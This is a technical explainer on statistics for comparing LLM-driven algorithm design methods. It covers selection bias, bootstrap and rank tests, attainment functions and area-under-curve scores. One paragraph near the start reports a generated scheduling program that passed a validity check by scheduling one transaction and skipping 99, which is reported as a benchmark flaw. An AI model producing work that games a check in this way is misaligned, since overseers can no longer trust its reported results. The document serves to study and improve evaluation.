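On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud data centres, the strategy EvoX ranked last on one run and first on the best of forty. Such a reversal can reflect a real difference in how much the methods' scores vary. A method with an average score of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.05 typically loses to one with 0.50 and 0.01 on a single run. But if the scores follow a normal distribution, its best of ten runs averages 0.557, against 0.515 for the steadier method. When only forty runs are available, however, the best of forty is the highest score observed, so one exceptional run can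 determine the winner. For this reason, Oved and colleagues also show the results without the top runs.

The extra runs also exposed a fault in one benchmark. On a task about scheduling 100 database transactions, the strategy AdaEvolve scored more than four times as high as any other. Its program scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99, but still passed the validity check. Only two of the forty design runs produced such a program, so a group that did three runs would have had about an 85% chance of missing the fault.

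### Lucky candidates

The selection bias that affects finalists also affects the candidates within a design run. If 100 candidates are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.01, the top-scoring one will look about 0.025 better than it is. A standard error of 0.01 is realistic, because LLaMEA gives each candidate 216 solver runs, and a standard deviation of 0.10 between seeds would then leave a standard error of 0.007 from the seeds alone.

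The bias is smaller when the candidates really differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a model of selection among $K$ candidates. In its simplest form, true quality varies with standard deviation $s$ and each score has an independent error with standard deviation $e$. If $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal numbers, the winner's score is too high by

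$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,m_K,$$

and the winner is truly better than the average candidate by $s^2m_K/\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$. For 100 candidates and an error of 0.01, this gives:

| Spread of true quality, $s$ | Excess in the winner's score | Winner's true lead over the average candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.03 | 0.008 | 0.071 |

Selection mostly picks the better candidates early in a design run, when some are much better than others. Near the end, when the loop is refining one good program and the differences are small, it increasingly picks candidates that scored well by luck.

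Hu and Tang measured the bias in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better. When the loop scored each version on 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Loops that write optimisation algorithms select versions in the same way, but the size of their bias may differ.

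The remedy, as with validation instances, is to run the finalists again on fresh instances with fresh seeds. Fresh seeds alone would correct only for lucky seeds. Hu and Tang tested this remedy on a small scale by scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error was as large as a typical gain, so the fresh test also has to be large.

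Re-evaluation corrects the published number, but it doesn't necessarily lead to a better program. Hu and Tang also tried a stricter loop, in which a candidate chosen on half of the questions was accepted only if it also won on the other half. The final results were no better than the ordinary loop's, and on one task they were significantly worse.

### Simple sampling against ShinkaEvolve

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) shows how such luck can distort a comparison of design methods. The paper compares ShinkaEvolve, which evolves programs from an archive, with two much simpler methods. Random sampling gives the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling works in batches and adds a few randomly chosen programs from the previous batch to the prompt.

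In one experiment, each method designed agent scaffolds, which are programs that organise several calls to a language model to answer a question. The search scored each scaffold on the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics competition, running each question three times, and the final test used the 2025 questions. The winning scaffolds scored more than ten percentage points lower on the test than in the search. A hand-written scaffold that takes a majority vote among several answers dropped only about five points, and it beat all the automatically designed ones on the test.

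The 2025 questions were probably harder, so this drop alone doesn't prove that luck was involved. But Gideoni and colleagues also repeated the evaluation ten times on the same 2024 questions, and the designed scaffolds still scored lower than the searches had reported, which question difficulty can't explain. Luck could plausibly produce an effect of this size. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of one accuracy figure to 0.5 points would take about 60 repetitions per question, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 2.2 points with three repetitions. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then appear about five points better than it is.

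After ten repetitions, the probability that ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would beat the one from random sampling in a single evaluation was 0.49. The comparison was between scaffolds rather than optimisation algorithms, and it used only one finished program from each method. The repetitions therefore reduce the noise in those two programs' scores but don't show how either method would do in a new design run.

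Repeating every evaluation ten times during the search would take a lot of compute. Gideoni and colleagues recommend an evaluation cascade, which tests every candidate briefly and then tests only the most promising ones at greater length. For example, testing 50 candidates three times each and the top ten another ten times takes $50\times3+10\times10=250$ evaluations, half of the 500 needed to test all of them ten times. A cascade can discard a good candidate that was unlucky in the short test. The winner's score in the longer test is also slightly inflated, so a published figure needs a fresh evaluation. Random sampling with a cascade found a scaffold that did better than any found without a cascade and about as well as a majority vote among ten answers.

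The experiment closest to algorithm design used ALE-Bench Lite, a set of ten hard optimisation problems for which the model writes heuristics. Each method generated 50 programs per problem. Random sampling and sequential sampling each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten problems.

If two methods were equally likely to win each problem, one or the other would win at least eight out of ten about 11% of the time. The second simple method provides only partly independent confirmation, because both simple methods were compared with the same ShinkaEvolve results. Gideoni and colleagues say the evaluation has low variance, but they mean that a finished program's score varies little when it is rescored, not that results vary little when the search is repeated. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery brings no large advantage at 50 programs, and weaker evidence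 that simple sampling is better.

A smaller experiment shows how easily a few design runs can mislead. On a problem about packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve matched its best known result in three out of three runs when the prompt contained expert hints and in one out of three without them. The hints may well help, but six runs are too few to establish that, because with four successes in six runs, a split at least this uneven would occur 40% of the time even if the hints made no difference.

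### The probability of improvement

The figure of 0.49 is a probability of improvement, a measure that Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend for comparing systems that learn by trial and error. With $n$ scores $a_i$ for algorithm $A$ and $m$ scores $b_j$ for algorithm $B$, it is the share of all pairs that $A$ wins, counting a tie as half a win:

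$$P(A>B)=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}S(a_i,b_j),\qquad S(a,b)=\begin{cases}1&a>b\\ \tfrac12&a=b\\ 0&a<b.\end{cases}$$

If $A$ scores 0.50, 0.56 and 0.61 and $B$ scores 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58, then $A$ wins five of the nine pairs, so the probability is 0.56. With several tasks, the probability is calculated for each task and then averaged, as described in Google's *RLiable* (2021).

The probability of improvement ignores the size of each win. Gideoni and colleagues give the example of a scaffold that always scores 20% and another that scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The erratic one has the higher mean, 20.8%, but the steady one wins 90% of the pairs. Someone who will do only one run may prefer the steady scaffold, while someone who can do many runs and keep the best answer should prefer the erratic one. Publishing the mean difference alongside the probability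 of improvement lets readers decide for themselves.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to outliers than the mean and needs fewer runs than the median. For design runs, however, the outliers may be the results of interest. FunSearch found its record cap set in 4 of 140 runs, and an interquartile mean would discard all four.

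### Pairing and resampling

Some instances are harder than others for every algorithm. Suppose algorithm $A$ scores 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 on three instances, and $B$ scores 0.87, 0.58 and 0.27. If a researcher treats these as two unrelated groups, the difference in mean score, 0.027, has a standard error of 0.245 and looks like noise. Subtracting the scores instance by instance gives 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03, and the mean of these differences has a standard error of only 0.003. Running both algorithms on the same instances and analysing the differences therefore removes most of the variation without extra runs. Using the same seed number for both algorithms usually removes much less, because they use their random numbers differently.

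When the scores don't follow a convenient distribution, a bootstrap can provide the interval. It imitates a repetition of the experiment by drawing new samples from the data. For claims about a design method, the samples have to consist of whole design runs and whole instances:

1. Put the leads over the baseline in a table with one row per design run and one column per instance, averaging over seeds in each cell.
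2. Draw $R$ rows at random, allowing repeats, and separately draw $I$ columns.
3. Average the cells where the chosen rows and columns meet.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Owen calls this the pigeonhole bootstrap. Drawing individual cells would treat every cell as independent and, in a table with 50 columns, understate the variance from design runs by a factor of about 50. No bootstrap is exact for such tables, but Owen shows that drawing rows and columns separately tends to give slightly too wide intervals when there are many of both. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the method to more than two factors, so seeds can be resampled too if each seed number means the same thing across the table.

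With few design runs, bootstrap intervals are too narrow. Resampling $R$ runs captures on average only $(R-1)/R$ of the variance between them, which is two thirds for three runs and 90% for ten. Agarwal and colleagues checked bootstrap intervals against 200 runs of one learning system and found that intervals from three runs contained the true value too rarely.

### Rank tests and their unit of repetition

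The $p$-value from a significance test is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its $p$-value is below 0.05. Rank tests use only the order of the scores, so a few extreme values can't dominate the result.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is the standard choice for paired differences. Suppose the generated algorithm leads the baseline by 0.04, 0.03, −0.01, 0.02 and 0.06 on five instances. When the differences are ranked by absolute size, the loss has rank 1 and the wins have ranks 2 to 5. Only 2 of the 32 possible patterns of wins and losses are at least this favourable to the generated algorithm, and counting the equally extreme patterns for the baseline gives $p=4/32=0.125$. Even five wins would give 0.0625, so a two-sided test on five instances cannot reach significance at the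 0.05 level. Friedman's test also uses ranks, but compares several algorithms by ranking them on each instance.

The Mann–Whitney test, the equivalent for two separate groups, has a similar limit for design runs. With three runs per method, the smallest possible $p$-value is 0.10, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. It is 0.029 with four runs and 0.008 with five. The usual one to three design runs are therefore too few for this test to give a significant result.

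Some studies avoid the limit by testing over instances. *Beyond Average Performance* (2026) averaged three design runs on each test instance and applied the Wilcoxon test to the instances. This is a valid way to test whether the algorithms from those three runs are better on other instances of the same kind. But with thousands of instances, the $p$-value can be tiny even if the next design run would produce a worse algorithm. The paper also describes the variation between the three runs as low, which is relevant evidence for the method, though three runs are too few to measure it well.

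A large sample can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues therefore advise against simple significance tests and prefer intervals, which show both the size of a difference and its uncertainty. If a 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.001 to 0.002, the lead is significant but probably too small to matter.

### BLADE's comparison of four language models

Running more tests makes a false positive more likely. If there is no real difference in any of ten independent tests, the chance that at least one has a $p$-value below 0.05 is $1-0.95^{10}\approx40\%$. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Campelo and Wanner use Holm's version, which is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest of ten $p$-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first $p$-value that exceeds its threshold.

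An experiment in *BLADE* shows what difference this makes. The researchers used LLaMEA with four language models to design algorithms for ten settings, five of them single functions and five of them groups of functions. They then tested the final algorithms on new instances and compared the models with pairwise t-tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash was significantly better in two settings:

| Setting | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Other three models | $p$-value |
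|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp ridge function | 0.51 | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.047 |
| Group of separable functions | 0.82 | 0.48 to 0.58 | 0.002 |

With ten tests, the threshold is 0.005, so only the result for separable functions survives. Holm's correction gives the same answer, since the next-smallest p-value, 0.047, is far above 0.05/9. Ten may be too few, because comparing Gemini 2.0 Flash with each of the three other models in every setting makes 30 tests and lowers the threshold to 0.0017, just below the reported 0.002. I would still take the result for separable functions seriously, because the lead of 0.24 over the next-best model is four times the larger of the two models' standard deviations.

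*BLADE* also observes that the smaller open models did not do significantly worse in most settings. This is weak evidence that they are equally good, because the scores varied widely. On the separable ellipsoid function, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.72 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.45, both with standard deviations of about 0.36. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take almost thirty design runs per model. *BLADE* does not state how many runs this experiment used, although its comparison of mutation prompts used ten.

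## How does an empirical attainment function describe performance over time?

A solver run has a best-so-far value after every evaluation, so repeated runs give a collection of curves. The simplest summary is a table of final values, which leaves out how quickly each run improved. Suppose algorithm A minimises a function in three solver runs of four evaluations each:

| Evaluations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
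|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Run 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Run 3 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A's final values are 2, 3 and 4. Another algorithm might stay at 9 for three evaluations in every run and then drop to the same final values. A table of final values would show no difference between the two, but A is the better choice for anyone who might have to stop after two evaluations.

Generated algorithms can lead early or late in a run. In the five-dimensional test by van Stein and Bäck, two of them were ahead of the tuned CMA-ES during the first 1,000 evaluations but not at the end. Another, ERADS, had a slightly lower area score than the tuned CMA-ES but was ahead of it after all 10,000 evaluations. Whether ERADS is better therefore depends on whether a user cares about the whole run or only its end.

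### The definition, worked by hand

Let $V_i(t)$ be the best-so-far value of run $i$ after $t$ evaluations. A run attains the pair $(t,z)$ if it has found a value of $z$ or better by then, i.e. if $V_i(t)\le z$. The empirical attainment function (EAF) is the share of the $r$ runs that attain each pair:

$$\hat\alpha(t,z)=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\mathbb{1}\big(V_i(t)\le z\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. After two evaluations, the three runs of A have reached 5, 6 and 4. Two of these are at most 5, so $\hat\alpha(2,5)=2/3$. Repeating this for other values gives the whole function:

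| Value $z$ | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | $t=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The shares never fall from left to right, because a run keeps its best value. They also never fall from bottom to top, because larger values are easier to reach. Each entry estimates the probability that a new run would attain that pair.

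Researchers first used the EAF for problems with several conflicting objectives. López-Ibáñez, Vermetten and colleagues (2024), in *Using the Empirical Attainment Function for Analyzing Single-objective Black-box Optimization Algorithms*, argue for also using it on single-objective problems, with time and solution quality as the two objectives. Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing*, call the EAF the standard tool for analysing anytime performance.

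### Fixed budgets and fixed targets

Each column of the table gives the distribution of quality after a fixed budget of evaluations. Each row gives the share of runs that have reached a fixed target within each budget. *Extensible Logging and Empirical Attainment Function for IOHexperimenter* (Dreo and López-Ibáñez, 2021) added the EAF to a benchmarking program because these common views are all slices of it. The final-value table contains the same information as the last column.

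*COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), the documentation of a widely used benchmarking platform, argues for measuring how many evaluations an algorithm needs to reach a fixed target error. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the evaluations is ten times faster, whereas a ratio between two errors has no general meaning, because the effort of halving an error differs from function to function. However, a user with a fixed budget needs to know which algorithm will be ahead when the budget runs out.

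Fixed targets also raise the problem of runs that never get there. Hansen and colleagues treat such a run as a failed attempt followed by a restart. Their average runtime is the total number of evaluations spent before reaching the target, including those in failed runs, divided by the number of successes. For a target of 3, run 1 of algorithm A needs four evaluations, run 2 needs three, and run 3 spends four without success. The average runtime is

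$$\frac{4+3+4}{2}=5.5,$$

which is longer than any of the runs. The figure is meaningful if a user would really restart the algorithm, but it depends on when the algorithm gives up. The EAF makes no assumption about restarts. It counts run 3 as not having reached the target, so the share stays at 2/3, and it describes nothing beyond the fourth evaluation.

### The older target-based curve

The older way to summarise a set of runs is to fix several targets and count how many the runs have reached. Let $Z$ be the set of targets and $|Z|$ their number. The target-based cumulative curve is the share of all pairs of a run and a target in which the run has reached the target by time $t$:

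$$\hat F_Z(t)=\frac{1}{r\,|Z|}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{z\in Z}\mathbb{1}\big(V_i(t)\le z\big).$$

For BBOB, COCO usually uses 51 targets between $10^2$ and $10^{-8}$, each about 1.6 times the next, as in Bodner's tests. In the small example, the targets are 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. After two evaluations, runs 1 and 2 have each reached three targets and run 3 has reached four. That is 10 of the 15 run-target pairs, so the curve's value is 0.667.

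Changing the order of the two sums shows that this is an average of the EAF:

$$\hat F_Z(t)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\hat\alpha(t,z).$$

At the five targets, the EAF after two evaluations is 1, 1, 1, 1/3 and 0, and the mean is again 0.667. As the targets become denser and fill the interval from $z_{\min}$ to $z_{\max}$, the average approaches an integral:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{z_{\max}-z_{\min}}\int_{z_{\min}}^{z_{\max}}\hat\alpha(t,z)\,dz.$$

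This EAF-based curve needs two bounds but no list of targets. With bounds of 2 and 10, its value is 0.625 after two evaluations. If run 1 had reached 4.1 by then instead of 5, the value would be 0.663. The target-based curve would stay at 0.667, because 4.1 still misses the target of 4.

Plots labelled "EAF" often show $F(t)$ rather than the full function of time and quality. Van Stein and Bäck's plots do this, with one line per algorithm. This makes it possible to show many algorithms in one plot, but a height of 0.5 can mean either that every run is halfway from the worst quality to the best, or that half the runs have reached the best quality and the others have made no progress.

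### Why the area under the EAF equals the mean AOCC

For a single run, the AOCC is the area between the curve of best-so-far values and an upper bound $z_{\max}$:

$$\mathrm{AOCC}_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max\big(0,\;z_{\max}-V_i(t)\big),$$

where $T$ is the budget. Each value holds until the next evaluation, so a run of four evaluations has three steps, and the fourth value doesn't count. With an upper bound of 10, the areas are

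- run 1: $2+5+5=12$;
- run 2: $4+4+7=15$;
- run 3: $1+6+6=13$.

Their mean is 13.33, and integrating the EAF gives the same number. After one evaluation, the EAF is 1/3 between 6 and 8, 2/3 between 8 and 9, and 1 between 9 and 10, so its integral up to 10 is

$$\tfrac13\cdot2+\tfrac23\cdot1+1\cdot1=\tfrac73.$$

The corresponding integrals after two and three evaluations are 5 and 6, and $\tfrac73+5+6=13.33$.

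López-Ibáñez and colleagues show that the two numbers always agree. The EAF is an average over runs, and the order of averaging and integrating makes no difference:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\int_{-\infty}^{z_{\max}}\hat\alpha(t,z)\,dz
=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\int_{-\infty}^{z_{\max}}\mathbb{1}\big(V_i(t)\le z\big)\,dz
=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\mathrm{AOCC}_i.$$

The last step holds because, for one run at one moment, the condition is true for every $z$ from $V_i(t)$ up to $z_{\max}$. This interval has length $z_{\max}-V_i(t)$, or zero if $V_i(t)$ is still above $z_{\max}$.

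The area under the target-based curve therefore approximates the mean AOCC, up to a constant factor. Researchers had used both measures as goals for automatic tuners before anyone knew the two were connected. López-Ibáñez and Stützle (2014), in *Automatically improving the anytime behaviour of optimisation algorithms*, treated the curve of a run as points in time and quality and used the area they cover as the tuner's goal. *Automated Configuration of Genetic Algorithms by Tuning for Anytime Performance* (2021) used the area under the target-based curve.

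The equality also saves work in a design loop. A test program can compute the AOCC when a solver run ends, keep only that number and discard the curve, then update the average after each new run. Statistical methods for ordinary scores also apply. The three areas above have a standard deviation of 1.53, so their mean has a standard error of 0.88, which is also the standard error of the area under the EAF.

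### The AOCC on BBOB

Errors on BBOB can range from thousands to less than a billionth, so an area on the original scale would depend almost entirely on the first few evaluations. Researchers therefore take logarithms. Let $e_t$ be the amount by which the best-so-far value exceeds the known optimum after $t$ evaluations, and let $\ell_t$ be $\log_{10}e_t$, raised to −8 if it is lower and reduced to 2 if it is higher. With a budget of $B$ evaluations, the normalised score is

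$$\mathrm{AOCC}=\frac1B\sum_{t=1}^{B}\left(1-\frac{\ell_t+8}{10}\right)=\frac1B\sum_{t=1}^{B}\frac{2-\ell_t}{10}.$$

This version counts all $B$ values instead of $B-1$ steps, which makes almost no difference when $B$ is 10,000.

Suppose a run of four evaluations has errors of 1,000, 10, 0.01 and $10^{-9}$. The first is above the upper bound and scores 0. The second scores 0.1, the third 0.4, and the fourth is below the lower bound and scores 1. The AOCC is the mean of these scores, 0.375.

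The formula $\bar\ell=2-10\,\mathrm{AOCC}$, where $\bar\ell$ is the average of $\ell_t$, converts an AOCC score back into an error. An AOCC of 0.55 corresponds to a typical error of $10^{-3.5}$, or about 0.0003. This typical error is the geometric mean over the whole run after applying the bounds. Raising AOCC by 0.03 divides it by $10^{0.3}$, or about two. ERADS's typical error is about half that of the default CMA-ES. These figures depend on the chosen bounds and budget.

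*LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026), a later version of the LLaMEA system, uses this score to give the language model feedback and to judge the generated algorithms. In *Geometric Probing for Algorithm Selection in Continuous Black-Box Optimization* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a model learns to predict the score, among other measures, to choose an algorithm for each function.

### Reading level lines

A full EAF has three dimensions: time, quality and the share of runs. Plots usually put time on the horizontal axis and quality on the vertical one, and use colour for the share. Contour lines mark where that share reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. At each moment, the 50% line gives the best value that at least half of the runs have reached. In a minimisation problem, lower lines are better, and the 25% line lies at or below the others because only a quarter of the runs have to reach it.

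With three runs, the possible levels are one, two and all three runs:

| Share of runs | $t=1$ | $t=2$ | $t=3$ | $t=4$ | Area over three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1/3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| At least 2/3 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| All | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 10 |

The middle row is the median line, but no single run followed it. Its first two values come from run 1, its third from run 3 and its last from run 2. A level line shows what a given share of runs had achieved by each moment, and different runs can make up that share at different moments.

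López-Ibáñez and colleagues also describe a kind of average curve called the Vorob'ev expectation, which is the level line whose area is closest to the mean AOCC. The mean here is 13.33, so the Vorob'ev expectation is the middle line, which has an area of 13.

The distance between the lines shows how reliable an algorithm is. If the 25% and 75% lines lie close together, most runs progress at a similar pace. If the 25% line drops to $10^{-8}$ while the 75% line stays at 1, at least a quarter of runs succeed and more than a quarter remain stuck at errors of 1 or more, a split that the mean of the final values would not show.

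López-Ibáñez and colleagues plotted the lines for CMA-ES and BFGS, a classical method that moves downhill using estimates of a function's slope and curvature. They used published data for all 24 BBOB functions in ten dimensions. Each function had 15 runs, each on a different instance and with up to 100,000 evaluations. BFGS improved faster at first and then stalled. The 50% and 75% lines of CMA-ES were better than those of BFGS almost everywhere, so they judged CMA-ES the more robust of the two.

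When a plot combines several functions, it shows shares of all runs across those functions. With 24 functions, a share of 25% can mean that a quarter of the runs on each function succeed, or that all runs succeed on six functions and none succeed on the other 18. Plotting functions separately, or in groups of similar ones, can distinguish these cases.

The EAF also doesn't show whether the runs that led early are the ones that led late. An extension called the second-order EAF relates each run's results at two moments. Of algorithm A's three runs, runs 1 and 3 had reached 5 or better after two evaluations, and one of those two reached 3 or better after four, so the estimated chance of reaching 3 given that early success is 1/2. López-Ibáñez and colleagues suggest this measure for algorithms that change their behaviour partway through a run. Many generated algorithms follow a global search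 with a local one, and the measure could show whether the local search improves slow runs or only those already doing well.

### Reading difference plots

One can compare two algorithms by subtracting one EAF from the other at every pair $(t,z)$ and colouring each point by which algorithm leads. Suppose algorithm B starts slowly, with best-so-far values of 9, 7, 3, 1 in its first run, 8, 6, 2, 2 in its second and 9, 8, 4, 1 in its third. At $(2,5)$, A's share is 2/3 and B's is 0, so A leads by 0.67. At $(4,2)$, A's share is 1/3 and B's is 1, so B leads by 0.67. The plot would show A's colour on the left and B's at the lower right.

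López-Ibáñez and colleagues report such a reversal on BBOB function 14 in ten dimensions. BFGS leads CMA-ES from 50 to about 3,162 evaluations. After that, CMA-ES leads and reaches an error of $10^{-8}$ more reliably. On this function, a user with 1,000 evaluations should choose BFGS, and one with 10,000 should choose CMA-ES. A table of final values would show only that CMA-ES finished ahead.

The plot rests on 15 runs per algorithm, so small differences in colour mean little. Where about half of the runs of each algorithm attain a pair, the difference between two independent shares has a standard error of

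$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{15}+\frac{0.25}{15}}\approx0.18.$$

A difference at a point chosen in advance should therefore be about 0.36 before anyone takes it seriously. Hansen and colleagues similarly warn that four successes in 15 runs are not significantly better than none. Distinguishing closely matched algorithms takes far more runs. Wurth and colleagues found that the EAFs of one algorithm and its closest competitor never differed by more than 0.04 on 5,000 MA-BBOB instances in 30 dimensions. The standard error with 5,000 runs is at most 0.01, but 15 runs could not have distinguished these algorithms.

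A difference plot can also compare one algorithm with several others. At each pair $(t,z)$, one subtracts the highest share among the others from that algorithm's share. López-Ibáñez and colleagues compared CMA-ES, BFGS, differential evolution and Cobyla (which approximates the function with linear models) this way on function 11 in ten dimensions. Cobyla led the other three in the first stage of the search, BFGS in the second and CMA-ES in the last. After the first ten evaluations, differential evolution never beat the best of the others.

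This would be a good test for a generated algorithm. If the algorithm leads all of several human-designed baselines at any point on the plot, it is more likely than any of them to reach that quality within that budget. The test is slightly strict, because the highest of several noisy shares tends to overestimate the best baseline's true share.

### How much the choice of targets matters

The target-based curve is simpler than the EAF, so the EAF's extra precision matters only if it can change a conclusion. López-Ibáñez and colleagues tested this with 211 algorithms from the public archive of BBOB results. They ranked the algorithms by the area under the EAF-based curve, then by the area under target-based curves with 5, 10, 25 and 51 targets. They counted rank changes by adding up how many places each algorithm moved and halving the total, so two neighbours that swap places count as one change.

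| Targets | Rank changes in 2 dimensions | Rank changes in 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 298 | 163 |
| 10 | 174 | 81 |
| 25 | 118 | 49 |
| 51 | 101 | 65 |

Even with COCO's 51 targets, the ranking differs from the EAF's. Using more targets usually brings the two rankings closer, but in ten dimensions 51 targets did worse than 25, so the result also depends on where the targets lie.

These numbers are small for a list of 211 algorithms, since two unrelated rankings would differ by about 7,400 changes. With 51 targets, algorithms moved an average of 0.6 places in ten dimensions and 1.0 in two. The choice of targets therefore hardly affects whether an algorithm ranks near the top or the bottom, but it can change which of two closely matched algorithms ranks higher. New seeds or instances would probably move algorithms at least as much, since each had only 15 runs per function.

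For one run, the two curves can differ by at most $1/|Z|$ at any moment, which is 0.2 with five targets and about 0.02 with 51. The target-based curve was consistently higher, partly because it rises to $1/|Z|$ as soon as the run reaches the first target, when the EAF-based curve is still at zero. The size of this error varied between algorithms, so it could change their ranking. The gap between ERADS and the tuned CMA-ES is only 0.009, small enough for such errors to matter, which is a good reason to compute the AOCC directly.

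### What it costs

The number of steps to compute an EAF grows in proportion to $n\log n+rn$, and the storage in proportion to $rn$, where $r$ is the number of runs and $n$ is the total number of improvements across all runs. With 15 runs of 200 improvements each, $n$ is 3,000 and $rn$ is 45,000, which is trivial. With 1,000 such runs, $rn$ is 200 million. Merging very small improvements reduces both computation and storage.

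López-Ibáñez and colleagues sampled each run at 50 moments spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. They processed 1,295 sets of benchmark results in 432 seconds on one processor, about a third of a second each. Dreo and López-Ibáñez offer another approximation, a histogram that divides time and quality into a grid of cells.

One AOCC per run is enough to calculate the average score, but not to draw level lines or difference plots later. Recording the time and value of every improvement makes both possible and takes little space, because a best-so-far curve changes only when the run improves.

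The 2024 study used the R package eaf, which is now obsolete. eaf's maintainer directs users to packages such as moocore, which works in R and Python. IOHinspector (*Package for managing IOH data*) draws EAF plots and cumulative curves from benchmark results in Python.

### Confidence bands

At a single pair $(t,z)$, each run either attains the pair or doesn't, so the usual confidence interval for a proportion applies. If 10 of 15 independent runs attain it, the estimate is 0.67 and an exact 95% interval is 0.38 to 0.88.

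López-Ibáñez and colleagues note that a bootstrap can provide bands for the whole function. The bootstrap resamples whole runs, or whole instances if each has several seeds, and recomputes the EAF each time.

The bootstrap fails where no run has succeeded. If none of 15 runs has reached $10^{-8}$, every resample also gives a share of zero, so the band has no width, even though the true probability could plausibly be as high as 0.2. The exact interval for a proportion still has width in this case.

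*Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) documents a similar failure for tuning curves, which show the best result a search for good settings has found after a given number of attempts. In simulations with 50 attempts, the coverage of 95% bootstrap bands was close to 95% at the start of the curve but then fell sharply. The size of the problem may differ for EAFs, but resampling has the same weakness there, because it can't produce a result better than the best one observed.

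As with repeated significance tests, bands that are correct at each point can still be wrong somewhere on the plot, and a reader's eye goes to exactly those places. A simultaneous band avoids this by covering the whole curve with 95% probability. For one fixed time $t$, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives such a band for all values of $z$ at once:

$$\hat\alpha(t,z)\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2r}}.$$

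The margin of error on an empirical attainment function is ±0.35 with 15 runs, ±0.14 with 100, and ±0.05 with about 740. A comparison can use fewer runs if the researchers choose one or two budgets and targets before they see the data.

### Curves over a design run

A design run also makes progress over time, measured in candidates instead of function evaluations. *AdaEva* (2026), which speeds up design runs by testing candidates on only some of the instances, therefore reports the AOCC on held-out BBOB instances after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the design budget. In one experiment, algorithms from one version of AdaEva scored 0.584 in five dimensions after 20% of the budget, against 0.505 for those from a standard version of LLaMEA. In 20 dimensions the scores were almost equal, at 0.427 and 0.429.

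Such averages don't show how many design runs have produced a good algorithm, but a calculation like the EAF's does. One takes the algorithm that each design run would return after $k$ candidates, runs it on the test instances and calculates the share of design runs whose algorithm beats the baseline. If two of five runs beat it after 50 candidates and four of five after 100, the estimated success rate rises from 40% to 80%. Unlike a true EAF, this curve can fall, because the loop chooses by design score and may replace a good algorithm with a worse one that happened to score higher on the design instances.

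## How can curves and area scores over time mislead?

An area score is useful because users often don't know when a run will have to stop. If a run is equally likely to stop after any of its $B$ evaluations, its AOCC is the expected score of the best solution at that moment. With other beliefs about the stopping time, the expected score is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{B} w_t\,\frac{2-\ell_t}{10},$$

where $w_t$ is the probability of stopping after $t$ evaluations and $\ell_t$ is again the bounded logarithm of the error. *Automated Design of Metaheuristic Algorithms* (2023), a survey, considers such measures more informative than running time alone because they reflect the whole run. They can also separate algorithms that finish level. In *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics* (2024), which compares 294 algorithms on BBOB, a large share reached the same final value on the two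 easiest functions, so only their speed could distinguish them.

An area score depends on the bounds, the budget and the weight given to each moment, and changing any of these can change which algorithm wins.

### Bounds

Suppose algorithm A reaches an error of 0.1 immediately and stays there, while algorithm B stays at an error of 100 for 60% of the budget and then drops to $10^{-8}$. On the usual logarithmic scale from $10^2$ to $10^{-8}$, A scores 0.3 throughout. B scores 0 for 60% of the run and 1 for the rest, which averages 0.4, so B wins. If the lower bound is $10^{-4}$, the scale covers six powers of ten instead of ten. A has covered three of them, so it scores 0.5 and beats B, which still scores 0.4. The two algorithms tie when the lower bound is $10^{-5.5}$.

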